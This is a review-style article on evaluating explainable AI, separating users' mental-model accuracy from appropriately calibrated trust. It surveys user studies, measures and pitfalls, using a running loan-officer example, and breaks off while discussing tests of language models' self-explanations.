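# Mental-model accuracy and appropriate trust as separate goals in evaluating explainable AI

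## Explaining an AI system to the person who uses it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods and interfaces that give people reasons for, or accounts of, an AI system's outputs. It exists because many of the best-performing systems are opaque. A neural network turns its input into an output through a very large set of learned numbers, and a doctor or a bank clerk could not tell from reading those numbers why the network produced a particular output.

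An explanation can give its reader a correct picture of how an AI system behaves, and it can help the reader trust the system only as much as it deserves. Researchers test explanations by showing them to people and measuring what changes, but they often measure only one of these benefits and assume the other follows.

### A loan officer with a fallible adviser

Suppose a loan officer at a bank uses a model that reads each application, predicts whether the applicant would repay, and recommends approval or refusal. Of 100 applications for which the bank later learned the right answer, the model got 80 right. The officer makes the final decision, but nothing on the screen shows which 20 recommendations are wrong.

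The model recommends refusing someone, and the officer wants to know why. The system's designers could have built it to give any of several kinds of answer.

| Kind of explanation | What the officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Two missed payments counted most against this application, then a short time in the current job. Income counted slightly in its favour. |
| Counterfactual | With one missed payment instead of two, the model would have recommended approval. |
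| Similar examples | Three past applications that look like this one. All three borrowers defaulted. |
| Global rules | The model refuses anyone with more than one missed payment in two years, unless income is very high. |
| A language model's stated reasons | A paragraph of ordinary prose arguing for refusal. |

A second program usually calculates feature importance for an opaque model from the outside. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the opaque one near a single case, and the simple model's weights become the explanation. SHAP divides the model's output among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

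Counterfactuals suit a person who wants a different result, such as the loan applicant in Ma's *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) who was refused and asks how to get approved. Similar examples come from the model's training data. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) warn in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* that these examples can mislead when the data are unevenly spread. Global rules often come from a small decision tree or rule list that engineers train to imitate the real model.

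A language model generates stated reasons word by word, like all its text, and nothing in that process ensures that they match the computation behind the recommendation. Imitation models have a milder form of this problem because they can imitate the system poorly. Researchers use *fidelity* to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the system computes.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as this refusal, while a *global* explanation describes how the model works overall. The rules in the table are global and the other entries are local, although feature importance and examples also come in global versions. Ma uses the word "explanation" more broadly and counts a model's overall accuracy as a global one, so "right on 80 of 100" would count as an explanation. The officer can learn a good deal from that figure about how far to trust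 the model, but nothing about how the model works.

In practice the officer would most likely get local feature importance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, of which 58 used feature importance and 8 used counterfactuals. Sixty-nine studies offered only local explanations and 4 offered only global ones, so participants in most studies had to build their picture of the model one case at a time.

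### Two questions for the officer

The officer has two things to work out. The first is what the system will do and why. An officer who can answer that has an accurate *mental model*, the psychologists' term for a person's working beliefs about how a system operates, what it will output and where it fails.

The other question is "Should I go along with it here?" This is a matter of *trust*, the attitude that the system will serve its user well in a situation where a failure would do harm, and of *reliance*, the act of following the system's output. The bank wants trust and reliance that fit the model, overall and from case to case, because more is not automatically better. An officer who follows all 100 recommendations gets 20 applications wrong, while an officer who ignores the model disregards 80 good recommendations.

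Predicting a model's decision and judging whether it is right require different facts. A loan officer who knows that the model marks people down heavily for missed payments can predict that it will refuse an applicant who has missed several. To judge whether the refusal is a mistake, the officer also needs to know about the applicant, who may have missed the payments during a hospital stay that the application form has no place to record.

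### Where the pairing came from

Psychologists studied both questions long before the term XAI existed, and *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) draws on both literatures. In the 1980s, researchers on mental models asked people to think aloud while using a device, and inferred from the transcripts how those people thought it worked. Other researchers studied when operators trust automation. Dzindolet and colleagues, for instance, examined trust in a program for finding camouflaged soldiers in aerial photographs, and varied how often the program made errors. The metaphor of *calibration*, in which trust is adjusted until it matches the machine's reliability, comes from this second literature.

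The goals of understanding and appropriate trust came together in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI partly to the field's own success. Early systems reasoned in logical steps that they could print out, but they were brittle, and the machine-learning methods that overtook them were harder to explain. DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) credits the announcement with bringing the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers.

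DARPA's explainable AI programme started in May 2017. Gunning and Aha's 2019 paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, includes "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" in a short list of questions that a user might ask a system. The programme's evaluation scheme, however, puts them under separate headings. "Mental Model" covers understanding single decisions and the whole model, as well as predicting what the system will do. "Trust Assessment" covers appropriate future use and trust.

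How to measure any of this was an open problem, and DARPA admitted as much, calling it "a research challenge in its own right". Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation and advised on evaluation. From that work came a paper by Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman that later evaluators have leaned on heavily. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, kept apart several things that a developer might be tempted to lump together:

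- whether an explanation looks good to an independent judge
- whether users find it satisfying
- how well users understand the system
- how curious they are about it
- whether their trust and reliance are appropriate
- how well the person and the machine perform together

They also linked these measures by a hypothesis, that a good mental model leads to appropriate trust.

The 2023 revision keeps separate measures for mental-model accuracy and appropriate trust, but the two goals still overlap in places. Both versions list ten questions that might lead a user to seek an explanation, along with the goal behind each. For "What will it do next?", the goal is a feeling of trust based on the system being observable and predictable. Both versions therefore classify a question about the system's behaviour as a question about trust.

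### Goals, measures and kinds of user

Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers and distinguished between a *design goal*, which is what the makers of an explanation want it to achieve, and a *measure*, which is what evaluators record. The design goals include algorithmic transparency, meaning that users come to see how the system works. The measures include the user's mental model. User trust and reliance is both a design goal and a measure.

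Studies frequently don't pair the goal of transparency with a measure of mental models, or the goal of trust with a measure of trust, as one would expect. Mohseni and colleagues tabulate 42 papers by goal and by measure. A 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues appears under both goals but only one measure, trust and reliance. A 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues had transparency as its goal but recorded only how well people performed a task. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but it becomes a problem when a reader mistakes such a study's stated goal for its finding.

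The framework has weaknesses too. Its list of ways to measure trust includes how understandable users find the system, although that is a belief about understanding. Its trust goal also combines improving users' trust with letting them calibrate their view of the system's accuracy, and these aims can conflict. More trust would help a loan officer who ignores the model but harm one who already follows all its recommendations.

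Goals also vary with the user, and Mohseni and colleagues sort users into three groups:

- **AI novices** use everyday products that contain AI. Their goals are transparency, trust and reliance, protection against bias, and awareness of what happens to their data.
- **Data experts** include data scientists and specialists in a domain such as medicine, who use machine learning in their work but generally lack technical knowledge of the algorithms. They want to inspect a model, find its failures, and tune it or choose between models.
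- **AI experts** build the models and want to interpret and debug them.

At the bank, the applicant is a novice and the engineer who maintains the model is an AI expert. The loan officer, who knows lending but not machine learning, most resembles a data expert, but has to decide every day whether to follow a recommendation, which the scheme lists as a goal for novices. Mohseni and colleagues say that the grouping is a convenience and that goals overlap. That seems right, because a professional who takes advice from a model needs an answer to both questions.

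### What studies measure

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) sorted 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences by what they measured. Of these, 31 measured trust and 25 tested understanding objectively, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. Only 3 did both. The trust papers more often asked participants how well they *felt* they understood the model. Nine of the 31 did so, including the 3 that also ran a test.

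The number of studies that measured both mental-model accuracy and appropriate trust matters more than the totals, because a study can show whether the two are correlated only if it measures both in the same people. Both goals get plenty of attention across the field, but few of these studies measured them together.

Reliance appears less often in the broader surveys. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list trust in 29 of the 82 healthcare studies, understanding of the model's behaviour in 24 and reliance in 2. Cappuccio and colleagues, who surveyed explanation interfaces, list trust as the most commonly evaluated item, with 33 studies in one table and 28 in another. Understandability came next with 30, and reliance is not among their fourteen most common entries. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that 60 of its studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires,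 while 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. In a typical evaluation, then, researchers ask the loan officer "Do you trust it?" but do not check which recommendations the officer followed.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for studies of AI-assisted decisions that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. They screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies, only 4 of which also asked participants about their understanding of the AI.

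According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), most studies of whether correct explanations help people more than incorrect ones have looked at trust rather than understanding. But a person may trust a system more after an explanation without understanding how it works.

Recent work still relies on people's own ratings of their understanding and trust. In November 2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reported a test of explanations that a language model had written to accompany XAI charts. Participants rated their understanding and trust on five-point scales. With the explanations, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. These ratings cannot show whether participants had become better at predicting the underlying model's behavior, or whether their added trust in it was warranted.

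*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment with a chat assistant that explains a model's advice, treated understanding, trust, performance, reliance and appropriate reliance as five separate outcomes. To assess understanding, the researchers asked participants how well they thought they understood the features, then compared each person's choice of the three most important features with a SHAP ranking.

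## What makes a user's mental model accurate

A mental model is accurate to the extent that it matches the system. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, describe three ways it can fall short. The user can lack a relevant piece of knowledge, hold an irrelevant one, or connect the pieces wrongly. In one of their examples, users of a medical AI that looks for diabetes may not realise that it takes the time of day into account, which matters because meals change blood sugar.

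"Matching the system" is still vague because there are different things to know about a system. Hoffman and colleagues want explanations to answer "How does it work?", "Why did it just do that?" and "What mistakes can it make?" A user may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

### Process, behaviour and competence

A user's beliefs about an AI system can be about its *process* (how it computes its outputs), its *behaviour* (which output follows from which input) or its *competence* (where it is right and where it errs).

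Suppose the bank's loan model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote to approve or refuse. One loan officer has noticed that the model refuses nearly everyone with two or more missed payments unless their income is very high, and assumes that a programmer wrote that rule. This officer has a good grasp of the model's behaviour but a false belief about its process. The engineer who trained the forest understands the voting but can't predict how a hundred trees will vote on a new applicant. Another employee has seen that self-employed applicants usually repay even when the model recommended refusing them, and so double-checks those refusals. This employee has accurate knowledge of the model's competence but may know nothing else about it.

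People can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. If the model penalises missed payments, and renters at this bank tend to miss more of them, an officer who believes that the model penalises renting will predict many refusals correctly, but may wrongly predict a refusal for a renter who has never missed a payment. Schrills and Franke object to judging an explanation only by how many outputs people predict correctly, for the related reason that the count doesn't show which belief led to the wrong predictions.

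Nobody at the bank knows in advance who will repay, so the officer has to learn about the model's competence from its track record or from knowing what the application form leaves out.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, formalized the idea of competence. They define the *error boundary* as the line between the inputs that a model handles correctly and the inputs it gets wrong. For a model h that gives the output h(x) for an input x, the error boundary is a function f that returns "true" when h(x) is the correct action and "false" when it isn't. The user's mental model is another function, m, which returns "true" when the user expects the AI to be right. It uses the features that the user can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take prescribed medicine when the electronic record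 doesn't mention this.

The *decision boundary*, by contrast, separates inputs by what the model outputs. At the bank, it divides approvals from refusals, and the model can be wrong on both sides of it.

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. An AI called Marvin advised players whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept the advice or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers set the rule for defects at random so that skill at judging the objects wouldn't help, and players could earn a high score only by working out when Marvin failed.

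On average, players got better at this with practice. One of them faced a Marvin that failed on every small circle. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. Only after another mistake on a red one did she realise that the colour didn't matter.

Some error boundaries were harder to learn than others. Players scored lower when Marvin failed on two combinations of features ("red squares or small circles") instead of one ("red squares"). Their scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features.

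Randomness made learning harder too. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in its error region and never failed elsewhere, but players still improved over time. When it failed on 85% inside the region and 15% outside, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. The payoffs may account for part of this. Outside the region, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of one cent with a 15% failure rate, compared with four cents when it never failed there, so even players who had found the pattern had little to gain by acting on it.

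The study excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so its results describe people who did fairly well at the game. Players also found out immediately whether they had chosen well. But a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error, so there isn't much other evidence.

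A stable boundary between the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong also helps. In earlier work, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI with a more accurate version can make the human and AI perform worse together if the new version fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

As Bansal and colleagues point out, an explanation may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail. Developers can instead tell users about competence directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling them how an AI performs on subgroups of cases, such as a loan model's accuracy for self-employed applicants. The paper's term for these details is "behavior descriptions", although they convey competence in the sense used here.

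### Sound and complete explanations

An explanation can mislead its reader about the system by including something false or by leaving something out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from logic to distinguish these faults. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. If the bank tells an applicant that missed payments counted against her but omits that her postcode did too, its explanation is sound but incomplete. If it presents a simple list of rules as the model's reasoning when the model is a forest of decision trees, the explanation is unsound.

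Kulesza and colleagues tested both properties on a music recommender, with 17 participants who had no background in computer science. The recommender chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar taste, then chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. Participants heard up to eight songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each one.

The researchers varied soundness by explaining the song choices with the real ensemble, a single tree that they had trained to imitate it, or a "stump" that used just one feature. They varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners they showed and whether they included the system's certainty and a flowchart of the whole process. They scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to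 10.

Three of the four highest scores came from people given explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete. Most of the group given medium levels of both scored near the bottom, as did people given highly sound but incomplete explanations. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium level to work best and the highly sound, highly complete explanations to overwhelm people. Participants given the most complete explanations named more features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3).

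The researchers concluded from this that completeness matters more than soundness, but the evidence is weak because each version had only four or five participants. The researchers also found that fewer people understood how the system chose artists as soundness increased, and suggested that the detailed song sheets had distracted participants from everything else. But half of the people with highly sound explanations never received the flowchart that described how the system chose artists. The missing flowchart could explain the difference even if soundness did no harm.

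Every participant at some point thought the recommender had information that it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all of them had a full list of the song features it used. A complete explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that people will treat it as complete. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations to reduce the same problem, in which users infer incorrect things that an explanation never stated.

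How an explanation is delivered also affects how much users take in. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who received a detailed explanation all at once didn't consistently write better critiques than people who received a summary. Those who could open the detail step by step took in much more and found it about as manageable as a summary. Users still preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable.

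### Hard cases

Many people picture a computer as something that shows whatever they type and remembers it once they press "save". This simplification is false and explains very little about how a computer operates, but it lets people correctly predict that they will lose their work if they switch off without saving. Kulesza and colleagues use it to illustrate a *functional* mental model, which is enough for using a thing, as opposed to a *structural* one, which covers how and why it works.

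A simplification that is plainly false can be just as useful. The single tree in the music study misdescribed the process, but the researchers had built it to copy the ensemble's outputs, so a person who learned it might have predicted those outputs well. They didn't test this. They scored "a single path through a decision tree" as a mistake, although the medium group's sheets showed exactly that, so a participant who repeated the explanation faithfully could lose a point. This may have lowered the medium group's scores, but it can't explain the poor scores of people given sound but incomplete explanations, because they had seen the real ensemble.

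It makes sense to count a useful simplification as inaccurate about the AI model's process but accurate about its behaviour wherever the simplification's predictions hold. A loan officer whose rule of thumb matches 95 of a loan model's 100 recommendations knows a lot about the model's behaviour, but will be wrong about the other five.

A user can understand an explanation correctly and still have an inaccurate mental model of the system, because the explanation itself may be wrong. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) labels this case "I understand — but should I?" The user may accept an explanation with poor fidelity and have no way of noticing the fault.

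*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* used a SHAP ranking as its answer key. That ranking is itself an explanation, so agreeing with it shows knowledge of the model only as far as SHAP describes the model correctly. Researchers often have no better answer key for a real neural network because, as Schrills and Franke acknowledge, they may be unable to extract its workings or present them in a form that people can follow. Schrills and Franke therefore propose testing people on a mock AI whose rules the researchers have written. With a real system, researchers can at least compare users' predictions with the system's outputs.

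Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simulated systems, including a sugar factory. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them, while spoken instruction improved only their answers.

A loan officer could likewise have a reliable sense of which refusals to check without being able to say where it comes from. If the officer's choices consistently track the model's errors, that should count as accurate knowledge of the model's competence. Bansal and colleagues inferred their players' knowledge from what they accepted and what they overrode. Kulesza and colleagues scored only what people said or wrote, so they would have missed such knowledge. Beliefs about process are harder to infer from choices, because someone can use a system well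 with almost any theory of how it works.

### Feeling that one understands

*Perceived understanding* is how well users think they understand a system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction with an explanation in much the same way, as the degree to which users feel that they understand. This feeling can be badly wrong. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to overrate their understanding of how complex things work. Their participants rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain devices such as crossbows, or natural phenomena such as tides. The illusion was weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures.

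One cause of this illusion is that people mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing the mechanism. Feature-importance explanations seem likely to encourage this, since they name each part and give it a number. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion among people playing lenders on a fictional lending website. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default, and a table shaded each of the borrower's details according to its SHAP value. Participants worked either alone online or with a moderator on a video call, and rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

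| When participants rated their understanding | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model behaves | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

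The explanations raised the online group's ratings, and the test results then lowered them below their starting level. On average, people got 2.66 of 8 questions right online and 2.85 with a moderator, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Writing out an explanation was enough to lower ratings in the moderated group, who spent almost 11 minutes on it. The online group spent under 7 minutes, and their ratings didn't fall significantly until they saw their results.

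The test was hard. On six of the questions, participants had to place the predicted risk within a band of about 20 percentage points, and the typical wrong answer wasn't far off, so they had learned something. Because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, the study can't show how much of the initial rise in ratings reflected real learning. It does show that people with explanations in front of them can feel fairly confident and still be wrong about most of the cases they are asked about.

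### Learning about the AI or about the world

The explanation "two missed payments counted most against this application" describes the model. A loan officer may also infer from it that missed payments are the best sign that a borrower will default. The term "mental model" covers both beliefs about the model and beliefs about the world, and some studies that report a change in mental models have measured only beliefs about the world.

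Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) state in *Expl(AI)ned* that they studied beliefs about the world. They imagine a loan officer who learns that his AI relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones, and who then starts to judge his daughter's new boyfriend by his charging habits.

In their first experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers after reading ten facts about each one, mostly personality traits. They first decided alone, then with an AI's predictions for 20 borrowers, then alone again. Half also saw LIME explanations with the predictions. Predictions alone had no lasting effect on how people weighed the traits. People who had seen explanations kept giving more weight to a borrower's patience and competitiveness after the AI was gone, in line with the explanations.

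Participants did not accept everything the explanations showed, though. At the start, they relied most on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be nearly irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on screen, then returned to their old view. Explanations also made their decisions worse. With the AI's help, participants who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions, and the gap remained after the AI was gone. Much of the loss came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. Participants already distrusted these borrowers, and the explanations strengthened that distrust so much that participants often overruled the AI when it correctly predicted repayment.

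In the second experiment, 153 real-estate professionals estimated how much features such as a balcony add to the asking price of a flat in Frankfurt or Cologne. Those who saw SHAP explanations changed their estimates by an average of 299 euros per square meter. The change was about 165 euros for those who saw only predictions, and almost the same for those who had no AI. Explanations had more influence when they agreed with what a professional already believed, especially if the professional was confident in that belief.

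The professionals then priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. Those who had learned from the explanations that flats cost less in districts with few Green voters applied that pattern in Chemnitz, pricing a flat in such a district at an average of 3,140 euros per square meter. Those who had seen only predictions gave an average of 5,141 euros. Across all the Chemnitz estimates, neither group was significantly closer to the true prices.

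Neither experiment tested whether participants could predict the AI's outputs or tell when it would be wrong, so the results don't show whether anyone's mental model of the AI improved. They do suggest one way explanations could make an AI's errors harder to catch. To notice a mistaken refusal, the loan officer needs some understanding of borrowers that doesn't come from the AI. An officer who has come to weigh missed payments as the AI does may no longer think to ask whether the applicant was in hospital.

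## How studies test what users know about a system

Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, but they can ask people to describe what they believe about a system or set a task that accurate beliefs would help with. The choice matters because some people can either describe a system well or predict what it will do, but not both.

### Asking for an account of the system

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to draw out a mental model, and the table covers five of them. It also includes accuracy estimates, a measure that Lai, Chen and colleagues found in their survey of experiments on AI-assisted human decisions, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021).

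| Method | What the participant does | What it mostly captures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Says what they are thinking while they use the system | Beliefs about process | Transcripts are long and slow to analyse |
| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | Beliefs about process | Explaining can itself teach the participant |
| Diagramming | Draws the system's parts and how they affect each other | Beliefs about process | Drawing takes time |
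| Finding planted errors | Looks for mistakes that researchers put into an explanation | Beliefs about the points that contain mistakes | It misses beliefs about anything else |
| Accuracy estimate | Says how often the system is right | Beliefs about overall competence | The participant may not know which outputs are wrong |
| Prediction test | Predicts the system's outputs | Beliefs about behaviour | Results depend on the choice of cases |

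Open-ended methods can reveal beliefs that researchers didn't think to ask about. Kulesza and colleagues let participants talk, and would otherwise have missed that people thought a music recommender knew the singer's tone of voice. Teach-back can also teach participants while it tests them. Hoffman and colleagues list this effect as a strength, which it is in a classroom. In an experiment it is a drawback that is hard to avoid, because participants may finish the test with a better mental model than the explanation alone produced.

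To score an open-ended account, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking it into propositions and comparing them with an expert's. In their example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six propositions, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. If a participant makes five statements and three match the expert's, then 60% of the participant's statements are correct, and they cover half of the expert's propositions. These figures correspond to soundness and completeness. A cautious participant who makes one correct statement would score 100% on soundness but 17% on completeness. Both scores assume that the expert is right, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

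In the papers that Lai and colleagues surveyed, the most common objective test of understanding was to have people predict a model's outputs on new inputs, which thirteen papers did. Four asked people to estimate the model's performance, as Nourani and colleagues did, and four gave quizzes, such as Cheng and colleagues' quiz on a university admissions algorithm. Only one paper tested whether people could detect the model's errors, although that is the skill the loan officer most needs.

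Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method, because people who do well on one test may do badly on another. They cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In Berry and Broadbent's sugar-factory study, people got better at controlling the factory with practice but no better at answering questions about it. Each measure captures a different kind of knowledge, so neither result means that one of the measures was faulty.

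They also recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. The reasons could show, for example, that a loan officer who predicts refusals correctly wrongly believes that the model penalises renting. To save effort, they suggest giving the slower tests to only 10 or 12 participants and, if the results agree with task performance, relying on task performance in later studies. With so few people, though, the two measures could easily seem to agree by chance.

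### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two kinds of prediction test in 2017, and most later studies use some version of them. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the system's output on a new input. A careful version has four steps:

1. The participant studies some inputs along with the system's outputs.
2. The participant predicts the outputs for a new set of inputs.
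3. The participant studies the original inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the new set again.

In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input, the system's output and an altered version of the input, and predicts the output for the altered version. The participant then repeats the prediction with an explanation of the original output. Lai and colleagues instead use the term for the reverse task, in which people say what change to the input would produce a different output.

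In either test, the measure of an explanation's value is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose the bank shows a loan officer 20 past applications along with the model's recommendations, then asks the officer to predict what the model would recommend if a detail in each application were changed. For example, the model recommended refusing an applicant who had two missed payments and a short time in the current job, and the officer has to say what it would recommend if the same applicant had five more years in the job. The officer gets 12 of the 20 altered cases right (60%) without explanations and 15 right (75%) with feature importance on the screen.

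The gain is a net figure, so the explanations may have corrected three predictions and changed nothing else, or corrected seven and turned four correct ones wrong. A bank would want to know which, because in those four cases an explanation misled its officer about the model.

### What can distort the gain

People can score well at predicting a model's outputs without understanding the model. If the model refuses 14 of 20 applicants, someone who answers "refuse" every time scores 70%. Subtracting the score people get without explanations helps, but an explanation could still increase the difference just by revealing that refusals are common. Researchers can prevent this by testing people on equal numbers of cases with each output.

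People who know the task well can also predict a model's outputs without understanding the model. The bank's model is right on 80 of 100 applications, so a person who knew the right answer to every application could predict 80 of its recommendations just by giving that answer each time. Choosing test cases so that the model is right on only half of them lowers that person's score to 50%, but participants then see a model that fails far more often than it would in actual use.

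Explanations can also reveal the answers to test questions. LIME displays a predicted probability, so a LIME explanation of a test case usually reveals the output. In a counterfactual test, the sentence "With one missed payment instead of two, the model would have recommended approval" reveals the answer if the altered application has exactly one missed payment. Researchers therefore need to keep the explained cases separate from the test cases, or alter them in ways that the explanation doesn't describe.

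When studies ask people to predict a model's output on altered cases, choosing how to alter the cases is difficult. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to go wrong in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Changing one feature at a time can't test whether an explanation conveys how features interact. Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically inconsistent patient record. If the altered case is too far from the original, people need knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing the weight the model attributes to a dollar bill.

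Marking predictions as right or wrong can hide real differences when a system has many possible outputs. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict an AI's next move at four points in a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. The numbers of correct predictions were 10, 3, 3 and 80. With nearly everyone wrong or nearly everyone right on each move, the researchers found no significant differences between groups that had seen different explanations. They then gave partial credit based on how highly the AI had ranked the chosen square. This revealed one significant difference, but it also made two of the moves too easy instead of too hard, because almost everyone now earned a high grade on them.

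When users are tested on what a language model will output, there may be no stable correct answer, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. If a model recommended approving an applicant on seven runs out of ten, a test based on one run could mark a user's prediction of "approve" as wrong by chance.

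### An early controlled comparison

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) combined several of these safeguards. They kept the explained cases separate from the test cases in forward simulation, measured how accurately people predicted the model's output before seeing explanations, and balanced the cases so that the model was right on half of them. They also required an answer on every item, because a method whose explanations apply to few cases would look better if people could skip the others. They say no earlier study had done all of this.

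The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Three were excluded and ten others were tested twice, which gave 39 tests containing 2,166 predictions. In the tests that used text, a neural network judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative. In those that used tabular data, a network judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

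Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the features that most affected the model's output. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would almost always stay the same. Prototype showed a typical case that the model treated as similar. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped. Composite combined the other four.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
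|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Before seeing explanations, people averaged 63% on text and 71% on tabular data. The table groups the same answers twice, by type of data and by type of test. Only two of its 20 changes, those for LIME on tabular data and Prototype in counterfactual tests, were statistically significant. Even if no method had any effect, about one in 20 would be expected to reach significance by chance, so these two results warrant some caution. The margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed moderate gains from the other methods.

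No group took the test twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice, though the many changes near zero suggest that practice didn't help much. Participants in the forward test also couldn't look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

An explanation can leave out information users need to predict a system's behavior. In one example, the network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that verdict. An altered version of the sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. Knowing that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive verdict doesn't help anyone predict the verdict when the word is absent. The network judged the altered sentence to be negative,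 and only 7 of the 13 predictions made with explanations were correct.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings didn't predict accuracy. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. People rated Composite explanations among the best, but these produced no clear improvement in accuracy. A developer who chose a method by asking users which one explained the model best could easily have picked one that didn't improve their understanding.

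### Testing what language models write about themselves

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used counterfactual simulation to test *self-explanations*, the reasons that language models give for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but it answered "no".

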